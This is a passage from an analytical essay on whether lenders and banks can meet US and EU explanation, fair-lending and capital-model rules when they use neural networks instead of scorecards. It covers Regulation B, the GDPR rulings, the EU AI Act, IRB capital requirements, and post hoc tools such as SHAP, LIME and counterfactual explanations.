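The choice of average can change the reasons. Suppose that all applicants, including the very safe ones, average 50 points for utilisation, 60 for length of history and 35 for enquiries. Under the second method the shortfalls are then 30, 25 and 20, and length of history moves from last to second. A lender that gives two reasons would name utilisation under both methods, along with enquiries under the first and length of history under the second. Both notices would comply. Even a scorecard's principal reasons therefore depend partly on a convention, so the lack of a single correct ranking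 is not by itself a fair objection to a neural network.

### When the points do not separate

A deeper problem is that the interactions between variables that can make the network more accurate also make its refusals harder to explain. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation that studies technology in lending, lists the ability to capture "context-specific relationships in borrower data" among the advantages of machine learning. For example, a card balance near its limit may be more worrying in someone who has just applied for five more cards. If a model learns this interaction, the effect of the balance depends on the number of applications, so neither has a fixed number of points of its own.

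Suppose a lender converts a network's output to the same scale, and the applicant again gets 70. Replacing all three inputs with values typical of applicants who just passed would raise the score by 45 points, to 115. Replacing utilisation alone adds 10 points, enquiries alone 8, and length of history alone 5, for a total of 23. The other 22 points appear only when the lender replaces utilisation and enquiries together, because the effect of each depends on the other.

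How the lender credits those 22 points depends on the order in which it makes the replacements:

| | Utilisation first, then enquiries | Enquiries first, then utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Credited to utilisation | 10 | 32 |
| Credited to enquiries | 30 | 8 |
| Credited to length of history | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 45 | 45 |

Enquiries are by far the biggest reason in one order, and utilisation is in the other. With the scorecard, each replacement adds the same number of points whatever the order. A lender can average over all the orders, as Shapley values do, which here gives utilisation 21 points and enquiries 19. But the lender has then chosen a rule for dividing the points, because the network does not contain a division of its own.

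The lender could instead report a combination of factors, such as "high card balances together with several recent applications for credit". This may be the most accurate reason available. It is practical for an additive model with a few terms for pairs of inputs, because those pairs are listed in the formula. A neural network has no such list, and 300 inputs can form 44,850 pairs and nearly 4.5 million groups of three.

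A lender that uses a network is also less certain of its legal position than one that uses a scorecard. The commentary accepts other methods if their results are substantially similar to those of the two average-score methods. A lender cannot calculate either for a network, so it has nothing to compare its own method with. The Act protects a lender that follows an official interpretation in good faith. A scorecard lender gets that protection by doing the subtraction in the table, whereas a network lender has to rely on the general requirement that its reasons be specific and accurate. This does not put the network lender in breach, because the commentary also accepts that "various methods" will do.

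A mistake in the method could affect every notice the lender sends, which exposes the lender to a class action. Besides compensation for actual losses, a court may award an individual up to $10,000 in punitive damages, and a class up to $500,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less. For a large bank, these sums are probably much smaller than the cost of defending the case and correcting the notices.

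### The withdrawn circulars

For three years from May 2022, the CFPB's guidance in Circular 2022-03 was that a lender using a complex algorithm still had to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. In a footnote, the bureau wrote that post hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

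The CFPB (2024) released a second circular, 2023-03, in September 2023 and published it in the Federal Register the following April. Under it, a lender may not tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample forms if the model used something else. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because it predicts income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or goods.

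A lender using a network with hundreds of inputs would find it hard to give reasons as specific as those in these examples. It would naturally group the inputs under broad headings to keep the notice short, but broader headings make the reasons less specific.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty remains, because the circulars were statements of policy that created no obligations, and most of the 2023 circular restated the commentary and an appendix to Regulation B, which are both still in place. The appendix still provides that a lender does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that otherwise harshly criticises the bureau's 2026 amendments to Regulation B, confirms in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity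 Act Protections in Regulation B* that they did not change the section on adverse action notices.

The main loss was the footnote on post hoc explanations. A lender that takes its reasons from an unvalidated SHAP ranking no longer contradicts the bureau's published view, though if an applicant sued, it would still have to show that the reasons are accurate. The bureau was also more relaxed before 2022. Consumer Compliance Outlook describes a blog post in which the bureau stressed that Regulation B is flexible and lets a lender name the known variables its AI model relies on, even if their connection with the decision may be unclear to the consumer. The regulatory duty stayed the same throughout, so a lender that plans to use a model for ten years would be unwise to rely on the current leadership's views.

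### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

In 1976, senators hoped that stated reasons would deter discrimination. The doctrine of disparate impact served the same purpose and gave lenders another motive to understand their models. Under this doctrine, a lender can be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group, even without intent to discriminate. The lender's defence is that the practice meets a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet.

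Regulation B had recognised the disparate-impact doctrine since 1977. The CFPB removed it in a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the rule, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the bureau found no support for the doctrine in the wording of the Act. A neutral criterion is now unlawful under Regulation B only if the lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

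To detect a disparate impact, a lender does not have to look inside its model. It can count how many applicants from each group the model approves. A readable model helps with the next step, finding the cause. With an additive score, the gap between the average scores of groups $A$ and $B$ splits by factor, just as the applicant's shortfall did:

$$\bar S_A-\bar S_B=\sum_j\big(\bar s_{j,A}-\bar s_{j,B}\big).$$

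If the groups differ by 12 points and 8 of these come from length of residence, the lender knows which factor it has to justify or replace. With a neural network, it would have to search for that factor by changing or removing inputs and retraining. Under the 2026 rule, liability under Regulation B depends on intention, which weakens one reason to choose a model that people can inspect. The rule may even create a small incentive to avoid such models, because a lender that sees a proxy in its scorecard and keeps it looks worse than one that never finds the same proxy in its network.

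The OCC had already moved bank supervision in the same direction. According to Banking Dive, it told its examiners in July 2025 to stop examining banks for disparate impact but to keep looking for intentional discrimination.

A national lender still can't ignore disparate impact. The Fair Housing Act covers mortgages and other loans secured on a home, and the Supreme Court held in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) that the Act allows disparate impact claims. The housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on these claims, but NCLC points out that they do not depend on it. For credit cards, car loans and personal loans, the claims rest mainly on state law. According to Greenberg Traurig, courts and enforcement agencies have read the fair lending statutes of New York and Illinois to allow them. NCLC names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strong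 statutes. On the day the federal rule appeared, New York's financial regulator wrote to remind lenders that a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

The federal rule may not last. According to NCLC, the National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in a federal court in Washington to have it vacated. Individual borrowers can also argue that the Act itself covers disparate impact, and since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute.

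Regulators still worry about proxies. In November 2026, PYMNTS reported a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending. The effect of rent records is easier to see in a scorecard, which shows it in a separate row, than in a neural network, which can combine the records with all the other data about the applicant.

### The quarrel over enforcement

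On 23 November 2026 Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the OCC's new AI framework for leaving borrowers unprotected. It said the framework does not address the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and lets banks decide how AI affects fair lending. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) quotes the group's director of AI, Evan LeFlore, who questioned how a bank that could not explain a refusal could call its processes credible. LeFlore gave the OCC some credit for addressing AI at all. The OCC does not appear to have replied publicly.

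The criticism is partly fair. The framework includes a general warning about opacity but does not explain how an examiner should check the reasons a bank sends out. For a neural network that only scores applicants, the OCC (2026) refers its examiners to the April guidance on model risk, which concerns the bank's validators, not its customers. Neither text therefore gives examiners much help in checking whether a network's stated reasons are accurate. This matters most at national banks with assets of $10 billion or less, where the OCC rather than the CFPB enforces the lending laws.

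The critics think the law already applies to complex models. In an August response to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, Better Markets (2026) wrote that the Act already requires specific and accurate reasons, and that regulators should enforce it and reject complexity as an excuse. NCLC (2026) told the same lawmakers that the duty already covers decisions made with AI. Better Markets also wants independent audits of lending models, which would be new. An applicant who receives a plausible but wrong reason cannot tell that it is wrong, so a system that relies on complaints will probably miss most such errors. An auditor with access to the model could test for them.

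### European data protection law

The European right to an explanation began in data protection law, and it covers much more than credit. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When it relies on contract or consent, the lender must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets people ask an organisation for the data it holds about them and, where it makes automated decisions, for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

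For years it was unclear who owed this information when one company calculated a score and another made the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, gave a lender a score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that only the lender had made a decision. On 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the lender did not know the logic and the bureau did not have to reveal it.

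The second case, C-203/22, settled what the information must contain. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer, identified in court papers as CK, a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing too weak. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a blog essay on the case, reports that an Austrian court found Dun & Bradstreet had neither given her meaningful information about the logic nor adequately explained why it could not.

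The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The firm need not hand over the algorithm, and doing so would not be enough, because the court held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation.

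This part of the ruling counts against the idea that a model satisfies the law because its formula is written down. A bank could print all the coefficients of its logistic regression, and most applicants would learn nothing from them. The bank would still have to put the formula into words, which is far easier with a scorecard than with a neural network.

The court also indicated that it might be enough for a firm to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A lender can produce this kind of counterfactual explanation for any model by changing an input and running the model again.

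A firm that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interest against the applicant's. American law largely avoids this conflict, because the lender names the factors in its notice but can keep their weights secret.

### Consumer credit law and the AI Act

Most consumer loans in the EU now come under a more specific rule. Article 18(8) of the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, covers creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing of personal data. An applicant may request a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They may also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision. These rights apply even if an employee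 approves the result, because the automated processing need only be part of the assessment. The directive does not cover mortgages or most loans above €100,000.

The AI Act adds duties for those who build and deploy high-risk systems, which include credit scoring models but not fraud detectors. Under Article 13, the provider must make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must, where applicable, describe how the system can help explain its output. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, using the interpretation tools available, and can disregard or override it. A bank that trains and uses its own credit scoring network has the duties of both provider and deployer.

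The Act's reference to interpretation tools implies that a bank may interpret a model's output with separate software, so the Act does not restrict credit scoring to models that people can read directly. A provider would still have to show that the tools work well enough for the purpose.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that Article 86 does not cover credit scoring, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right, and Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive does. On that reading, Article 86 could still apply to mortgages, which the directive excludes, if a person makes the final decision and the GDPR right does not apply.

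These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments adopted that year postponed the rules for high-risk systems such as credit scoring, including Articles 13 and 14, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, but it covers only systems that the chapter classifies as high-risk, so it will probably have little effect on lending before then. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive apply whatever method the lender uses, even if the AI Act turns out to exclude handmade scorecards.

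Górski doubts that technical explanations help consumers much, whichever statute requires them. Telling a person that their age of 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal leaves them no better able to respond, even though the lender has formally complied. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction" and proposes that lenders also justify their decisions by showing why their reasons are legally acceptable grounds for refusing credit. The Consumer Credit Directive gives this proposal some support, since it requires lenders to base their assessments on relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate information about the consumer's finances.

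This objection applies to scorecards as well. A scorecard shows that the lender takes away 29 points for two late payments, but not why that is a proper ground for refusal. Its developer has at least had to look at each row and could defend it one factor at a time, whereas nobody has to make the corresponding choices when training a network.

### Could a lender comply with a neural network?

In the United States, a lender could use a complex model to refuse credit if it can accurately name the principal reasons for each refusal. It might compare each refused applicant with those who just passed, as the official commentary on Regulation B suggests, and use an attribution method to divide the difference in score among the inputs. It would then group related inputs into factors that an applicant would recognise, while keeping those factors specific. Some vendors sell reason-code products for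 this. Finally, the lender would test the reasons on a sample of refusals by setting the named factors to typical values and checking that this raises the score more than doing the same with other factors.

The applicant with the 22 disputed points would pass this test. The order of replacement determines whether utilisation or enquiries ranks first, but replacing both recovers 40 of the 45 missing points in either order, so the lender can safely name both. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the principal reasons but not a ranking, so some ambiguity about their order is acceptable. The Fair Credit Reporting Act does require an order, which is harder for a bureau to provide when its score comes from a neural network.

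A refusal is harder to explain when it results from many small effects. If a network deducts one point from an applicant's score for each of 45 inputs, any four of those inputs explain less than a tenth of the total deduction. The same could happen with a scorecard of 45 rows, but scorecards rarely have that many, and a reader could see that the deductions were equal without using an attribution method.

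European law makes one part of the task easier. The lender can check a statement such as "You would have been approved if you had used 45% of your card limits instead of 90%" exactly, by rerunning the network with every other input unchanged, and it needs no rule for dividing interaction effects among the inputs. It must choose among many such statements, since a longer credit history or a smaller loan might also have changed the result, and it should avoid changes the applicant could not make. It must also describe the procedure and principles it applied, which a list of counterfactuals alone may not do.

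Applicants who contest a decision are entitled to have a person review it, and this is the harder requirement to meet. With a scorecard, the reviewer can check each row against the file and notice, for instance, that a late payment belongs to somebody else with the same name. With a network, the reviewer can correct wrong data, such as that payment record, and run the model again. But if the data are right and the applicant argues that the model has misjudged their circumstances, the reviewer has no written assumption to examine and must either assess the application afresh or defer to the score. A lender that wants to use a network in Europe therefore needs staff who can underwrite a loan without the model.

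## Models that set a bank's capital

A bank needs its supervisor's approval before it can use a model to set its capital requirement, but not before it uses one for lending. The supervisor can therefore refuse a neural network outright. In the euro area, the European Central Bank (ECB) makes this decision for the largest banks. In June 2024, these banks used their own models for about 60% of their risk-weighted credit exposure, according to the ECB (2025).

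### From a rating to a capital requirement

Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank estimates each borrower's probability of default (PD) and enters it in a formula set by the Basel Committee. For a home loan, the capital required per euro lent is

$$K=\text{LGD}\times\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{PD})+\sqrt{R}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.999)}{\sqrt{1-R}}\right)-\text{PD}\right].$$

LGD is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $R$, which is 0.15 for home loans, reflects how strongly borrowers' defaults tend to coincide. The first term in the brackets is the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse. Subtracting the PD removes the losses of an average year, which the bank should cover from its provisions.

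For a €200,000 loan with a loss given default of 20% and a probability of default of 1%, the formula assumes that 11% of such borrowers default in the bad year, and the bank needs about €4,000 of capital. If the probability of default is 2%, the bank needs about €6,250. A bank that underestimates its borrowers' risk therefore holds too little capital, and its shareholders gain from the mistake until the losses occur.

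Banks usually estimate the probability of default (PD) in two steps. First, a model sorts borrowers into grades. The bank then gives each grade a PD based on the long-run average of its yearly default rates, using at least five years of data from at least one source. A neural network that only sorts borrowers has to rank them well, but the probabilities it predicts need not be accurate. If it predicts that 1% of a grade will default and the long-run average is 1.8%, the bank uses 1.8%.

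### What each requirement asks of the method

The EU's Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), which puts the Basel rules into law, does not ban any method by name. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the detailed standards, published its *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2021) to examine how machine learning fits these rules. The paper covers models that have many parameters, need a lot of data and capture non-linear relations. These include large tree ensembles and neural networks but not ordinary regression.

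Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote the Basel Committee's 2001 warning about black boxes, which concerned models that a bank's own staff do not understand well. Several articles of the CRR also depend on staff understanding the bank's models.

Article 179 requires estimates to be plausible and intuitive. With a scorecard, the bank can show that every row moves the score in a sensible direction. With a tree ensemble, it can impose a monotonic constraint, so that the estimated risk never falls as late payments rise, and show the supervisor that the constraint holds. Developers can also constrain a neural network, but without a constraint the bank has to rely on tests and plots of the network's output. A plot of average effects can hide implausible effects on some borrowers. Suppose a higher card balance adds 4 points to the risk score of 90% of borrowers and takes 10 points off the score of the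 rest. The average effect is +2.6, which looks sensible. Separate curves for individual borrowers would reveal the reversal if the validators looked at borrowers whose scores fall.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the Dutch central bank and markets regulator said in 2024 that AI sometimes produces an unintuitive result that turns out to be a better estimate than a traditional model's. In such cases the rule makes the bank's estimates worse. But an odd pattern in past data may also come from an error in the data, and the bank may not find out whether the pattern is real until new borrowers default.

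The EBA's *Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2023), a report on the responses to the discussion paper, suggests that when a non-financial variable predicts default, the bank should work out how it affects borrowers' finances and whether a financial variable would predict default as well. For example, if the length of a customer's email address predicts default, the bank could check whether income predicts it equally well. This is practical for a scorecard with 15 rows, but in a neural network an odd pattern may involve a combination of five inputs that nobody has thought to examine.

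Human judgement must complement the model both when it is developed and when it is applied. Under Article 174, staff who develop the model must be able to judge whether the inputs contribute to the rating in line with their economic meaning. Staff who apply it must be able to override a rating, taking into account only what the model has not sufficiently covered. Suppose a loan officer learns that a small firm is about to lose its main customer. With a scorecard, the officer can see whether any row already reflects this. With a tree ensemble, the bank can at least check which inputs the trees use. A neural network normally uses all its inputs, and if a fall in the firm's account balance has already lowered the rating for the same reason, the officer could count the bad news twice.

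The requirement that management understand the model is one of the easier ones for a complex model to meet. Article 189 requires senior managers and the board to have a general understanding of the rating systems and a detailed understanding of the reports about them. The EBA recommends giving them high-level documentation that identifies at least the main drivers of the ratings. A bank can take these drivers from a scorecard's table or, for a tree ensemble or neural network, from a post hoc ranking of the inputs.

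Article 144 contains the "use test", which requires the ratings to play an essential role in risk management and credit approval. This is meant to stop a bank from building a model that understates risk just to reduce its capital. Any of the three methods can supply ratings for daily use, but the test makes it hard for a bank to use a neural network for capital and a separate scorecard for lending. If the network also decides loan applications, the bank must be able to explain refusals to applicants. The EBA therefore expects the EU's AI Act to affect capital models indirectly, though it considers the Act directly applicable only to models used in granting credit.

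The EBA warned that the test may also discourage banks from using machine learning internally, because a model that fails the capital rules is less useful to a bank that wants a single rating for both capital and internal purposes.

The documentation must set out the model's theory, assumptions, mathematical basis and weaknesses. The consultancy iason's *Argo Collection* (2025) explains that, under the ECB's guide to internal models, an independent expert should be able to understand, replicate and assess the model from its documents. A scorecard's developer can provide the table and the reasons for each bin. For a tree ensemble, the developer can list every split, and for a neural network every weight, together with the data and settings needed to train it again. An expert could use these records to reproduce the ratings exactly but would not learn from them why the inputs predict default,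 so the requirement to document the theory remains hard to meet for both methods.

Under Article 143, a bank needs approval before it makes a material change to an approved model, and must notify the supervisor of smaller changes. It may not split one large change into several small ones to avoid approval. The EBA treats a change as material if it significantly alters the ranking of borrowers or their distribution across grades. To apply this test after retraining a tree ensemble or a neural network, the bank has to score the whole portfolio again, whereas it can trace a change to a scorecard row by row. Under this test, even a change to every weight in a network could be immaterial if borrowers stayed in nearly the same order and grades.

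A model that keeps learning from each day's data is hard to use under these rules because it might need repeated approval. The EBA allows a bank to retrain a challenger model freely, because the challenger does not set capital. In 2026 the agency issued a final report with amendments that revise the test for which changes are material but keep the division between approval and notification, according to iason's *The EBA Streamlines Supervisory Approvals for IRB Model Changes* (2026).

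### What European supervisors expect of complex models

The ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide in July 2025. The latest update, in June 2026, removed material on another subject but kept this section, according to the consultancy Management Solutions' *Updates to the supervisory guides on internal models (EGIM, EGAM and EGMA)* (2026). The table compares the section with the EBA's recommendations.

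| | EBA recommendations | ECB guide, as summarised by Management Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Avoid it unless it improves prediction significantly | Justify it, and have validators challenge the justification |
| Explanation | Analyse the effect and weight of each input, check the economic sense, and write a simple summary | Suit the explanation to each audience; document the limits of the tools and assess them at least once a year |
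| Retraining | Retrain rarely and for a reason, such as a break in economic conditions | Include machine learning in the rules for model changes; normally plan an in-depth audit each year for complex or changing models |

Neither the EBA nor this summary of the ECB's guide specifies how large an improvement has to be. A bank whose neural network raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.81 cannot tell in advance whether its supervisor will consider the gain worth the complexity. In the EBA's example of how quickly complexity grows, a decision tree of depth two can use at most three variables and give four predictions, but one of depth ten can use 1,023 variables and give 1,024 predictions. A developer makes this change by altering a single setting, and validators should ask for the reason.

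The ECB also treats some explanation tools as models. A bank that uses such a tool to explain a neural network must therefore check both. Validators must also test whether the results depend on randomness in training. A neural network usually starts from random weights, so two training runs on the same data can put a borderline borrower in different grades. A logistic regression normally has a single best fit, so its validators don't need to run this test.

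The EBA has little evidence on how banks explain their models. It received only 14 responses, eight of them from associations, and says that most of the industry's experience was still short. It reports that Shapley values were the most common tool (40%), followed by better reporting and documentation (28%) and graphical tools (20%). The EBA describes these percentages as shares of respondents, but 40% of 14 is not a whole number, so they are more likely shares of all the tools mentioned. They indicate which tools banks favour, but not whether a supervisor accepted the explanations.

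The ECB has since made clear that its supervisory expectations are not binding, according to PwC Legal (2026), so a bank may try to satisfy the CRR in another way. But the bank still needs the ECB's permission, so the guide remains a good indication of the questions it will have to answer. The guide therefore constrains banks more than the American guidance on model risk, which is also non-binding but which a bank can depart from without first getting a model approved.

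### What banks use, and the Intesa Sanpaolo case

The EBA found that in 2023 most banks with internal capital models still used some form of regression, and only a few used decision trees, random forests or other machine learning. Banks that used machine learning mostly used it to sort borrowers by probability of default. Some used random forests or gradient-boosted trees only to choose the inputs for the main model. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) still describes logistic regression and related models as dominant in estimating default. It also cites a November 2024 EBA figure that 54% of European banks used AI for credit scoring and assessing creditworthiness, so banks appear much more willing to use AI in lending than in calculating capital.

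The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo went further than most banks in using machine learning. In its response to the EBA's discussion paper, it reported that in 2021 the regulator had validated the use of some machine-learning components in its rating model for small and medium-sized businesses in the retail portfolio (Intesa Sanpaolo, 2022). The bank expected validation of its model for retail customers in 2022.

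The approval shows that machine learning can form part of a model that sets capital, but it covered only components of a rating model, a much smaller step than replacing the whole model with a black box. The EBA describes a similar arrangement, in which a traditional model assigns a grade and a machine-learning module that analyses text can raise or lower it. A bank can limit the effect of such a module, for instance to one grade in either direction, and compare the ratings with and without it, which it cannot do when a neural network produces the entire rating.

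There is no clear public example of a neural network approved as the main model for setting a bank's capital. None of the uses that banks described to the EBA was identified as a neural network, although a module that analyses text could contain one. Supervisors do not normally publish the methods they approve, so they may have approved a network without outsiders knowing.

The lack of known examples is also only weak evidence that supervisors would refuse one, because banks may be waiting for one another to go first, which would leave supervisors few applications to approve or refuse. Another *Response to discussion on machine learning for IRB models* sent to the EBA reported that many banks were waiting for guidance, or for the first approvals, before risking money on such models. Several were already developing or finalising them, so far mainly for internal management. Earlier industry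 surveys cited by the EBA found that banks moved machine learning away from regulatory uses between 2018 and 2019, perhaps because they expected supervisors to reject it.

### How much capital a better model could save

A model that ranks borrowers better can reduce a bank's capital requirement even if the average PD stays the same, because required capital rises less than proportionately with the PD. Suppose a bank puts all its home loans in one grade with a PD of 1.5%. With an LGD of 20%, the formula requires capital of 2.61% of the amount lent. A better model separates the borrowers into two equal groups, one with a PD of 0.5% and the other with a PD of 2.5%. The formula requires 1.25% for the first group and 3.58% for the second, an average of 2.41%. The bank needs 7.6% less capital for the same loans and the same expected number of defaults.

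The best-known estimate of the saving comes from Andrés Alonso and José Manuel Carbó, economists at the Bank of Spain. Schwartz and colleagues cite their finding that machine learning could reduce required capital by 12.4% to 17%. Alonso and Carbó used loan data from one large Spanish bank to compare XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, with a penalised logistic regression. A bank that holds €5 billion of capital against similar loans would need €620 million to €850 million less.

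The figure is a reason to consider tree ensembles more than neural networks, because XGBoost and random forests ranked borrowers best among the methods in the study, which included a deep neural network. A bank with other products, or with better-prepared data for its regression, could save much less.

Some of a model's apparent capital saving can also come from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned noise in its training data, so it seems to separate good borrowers from bad ones more sharply than it really does. If the bank calculated each grade's default rate from the same data, the rates would differ too much between grades, and the formula would lower the bank's capital requirement without any fall in risk. The CRR therefore requires tests on borrowers and periods that the developer did not use. Supervisors have particular reason to ask for these tests when a new model appears to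 save a lot of capital.

### Would a stricter output floor solve the problem?

Basel III already limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. Once the output floor is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5% of what they would be under the standardised approach, which uses weights set by regulators. In the EU, the floor is due to be fully in force in 2030.

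Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors could admit complex models that perform well but fall short on explainability, if those models were subject to a stricter floor. They argue that banning such models from capital calculations would also weaken a bank's incentive to use them in managing risk. The use test supports this argument because it links a model's use in capital calculations to its use in risk management.

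As a hypothetical example of the proposal, suppose a neural network lowers risk-weighted assets by 15% compared with a scorecard, and supervisors set a floor of 85% for the network but keep the ordinary floor for the scorecard. For simplicity, the example applies each floor to a single portfolio, although the Basel floor applies to the whole bank.

| Risk-weighted assets (€ million) | Home loans | Small-business loans |
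|---|---|---|
| Standardised approach | 100 | 100 |
| Scorecard | 80 | 95 |
| Neural network, no floor | 68 | 80.75 |
| Neural network, 72.5% floor | 72.5 | 80.75 |
| Neural network, 85% floor | 85 | 85 |

Under the stricter floor, the network would still reduce the bank's risk-weighted assets by €10 million on the small-business loans. On the home loans, it would increase them by €5 million compared with the scorecard, so the bank would probably keep the scorecard there. A strict floor could therefore remove the incentive that the proposal is meant to preserve, especially where a bank's own estimates are already far below the standard weights. A floor of 75% would leave some saving on both portfolios but add little protection beyond the existing floor.

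A floor also limits the damage only if the network underestimates the risk of the whole portfolio. If the network wrongly rates builders as safe and shopkeepers as risky, the estimate of total risk may look right while the bank lends too much to builders. A floor would not help an officer decide when to override a rating either. Because the CRR still requires estimates to be plausible and intuitive, the EU would probably have to amend the law before supervisors could accept a floor in place of an explanation.

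Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also mention restricting complex models to certain types of exposure, which looks more promising. The latest revision of the CRR set a precedent by ending the use of internal models for equity holdings and of banks' own LGD estimates for exposures to other banks and large companies (ECB, 2025). Supervisors could start by allowing neural networks for credit cards, where a large bank sees thousands of defaults a year and can check the network's ratings against them. They could exclude networks from portfolios with few defaults, where a bank has too little data to train one properly and would take years to discover that it was wrong.

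## Explaining a neural network after it has been trained

The argument for explicitly parameterised models assumes that post hoc explanation tools cannot make up for a network's opacity. If they can, a lender could meet its duties by applying such a tool to whatever model predicts best, and the rules would hardly constrain its choice of method. British financial firms already use these tools. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the explanation methods they used most were feature importance rankings and SHAP.

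### How SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals work

SHAP divides a prediction among the model's inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Let $F$ be the set of inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and all the others have values from a reference group. The contribution of input $i$ is

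$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the change in output when input $i$ switches to the applicant's value after the inputs in $S$ have switched. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before $i$. SHAP therefore averages this change over every order of replacement, as in the earlier example where utilisation and enquiries shared 22 disputed points.

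The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the reference average. An input gets zero if the applicant matches the reference on it. If the model changes so that an input matters at least as much as before in every combination, that input's contribution cannot fall. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have all three properties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, adds that the result holds only once someone has chosen $v$, and that this choice has its own consequences.

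Shapley values can rarely be calculated exactly for a large network. A model with 652 inputs has about $10^{196}$ subsets of inputs, so the software samples some of them or uses another approximation. An exact algorithm exists for tree ensembles. For neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed a faster approximation that treats the inputs as independent and simplifies the network's non-linear parts. The same tool can therefore be less precise on a network than on boosted trees.

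LIME replaces the model with a simple one that holds only near the applicant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, described the procedure. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the applicant's record, runs the model $f$ on each, and fits a linear model $g$ to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}.$$

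Here $D$ measures distance from the applicant $x$, $\sigma$ sets the width of the neighbourhood, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for example by limiting $g$ to a few inputs. The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

A counterfactual explanation solves a smallest-change problem. If $t$ is the highest risk the lender accepts, the software looks for the record $x'$ that solves

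$$\min_{x'}\ d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\le t.$$

Górski distinguishes counterfactual explanations from actionable recourse, which tells the applicant what to do, such as cancelling some credit cards. "You would have been approved at the age of 50" may be a correct counterfactual for a 55-year-old, but it is useless as advice because the applicant cannot become younger.

Each tool suits some duties better than others, and each leaves the lender with something to choose:

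| Tool | What it calculates | Duty it suits | What the lender chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Each input's share of the gap between the applicant and a reference group | US adverse action notice; averaged over many applicants, a ranking for validators | The reference group |
| LIME | The model's slope near the applicant | US adverse action notice; spot checks by validators | The width of the neighbourhood and the number of inputs |
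| Counterfactual | The smallest change that would reverse the decision | European explanation to the applicant | The measure of distance and the inputs that may change |

### How the reference group changes the reasons

Suppose a model flags an applicant as risky only when their card utilisation is high and their credit history is short. Write $x_1=1$ for high utilisation, $x_2=1$ for a short history, and

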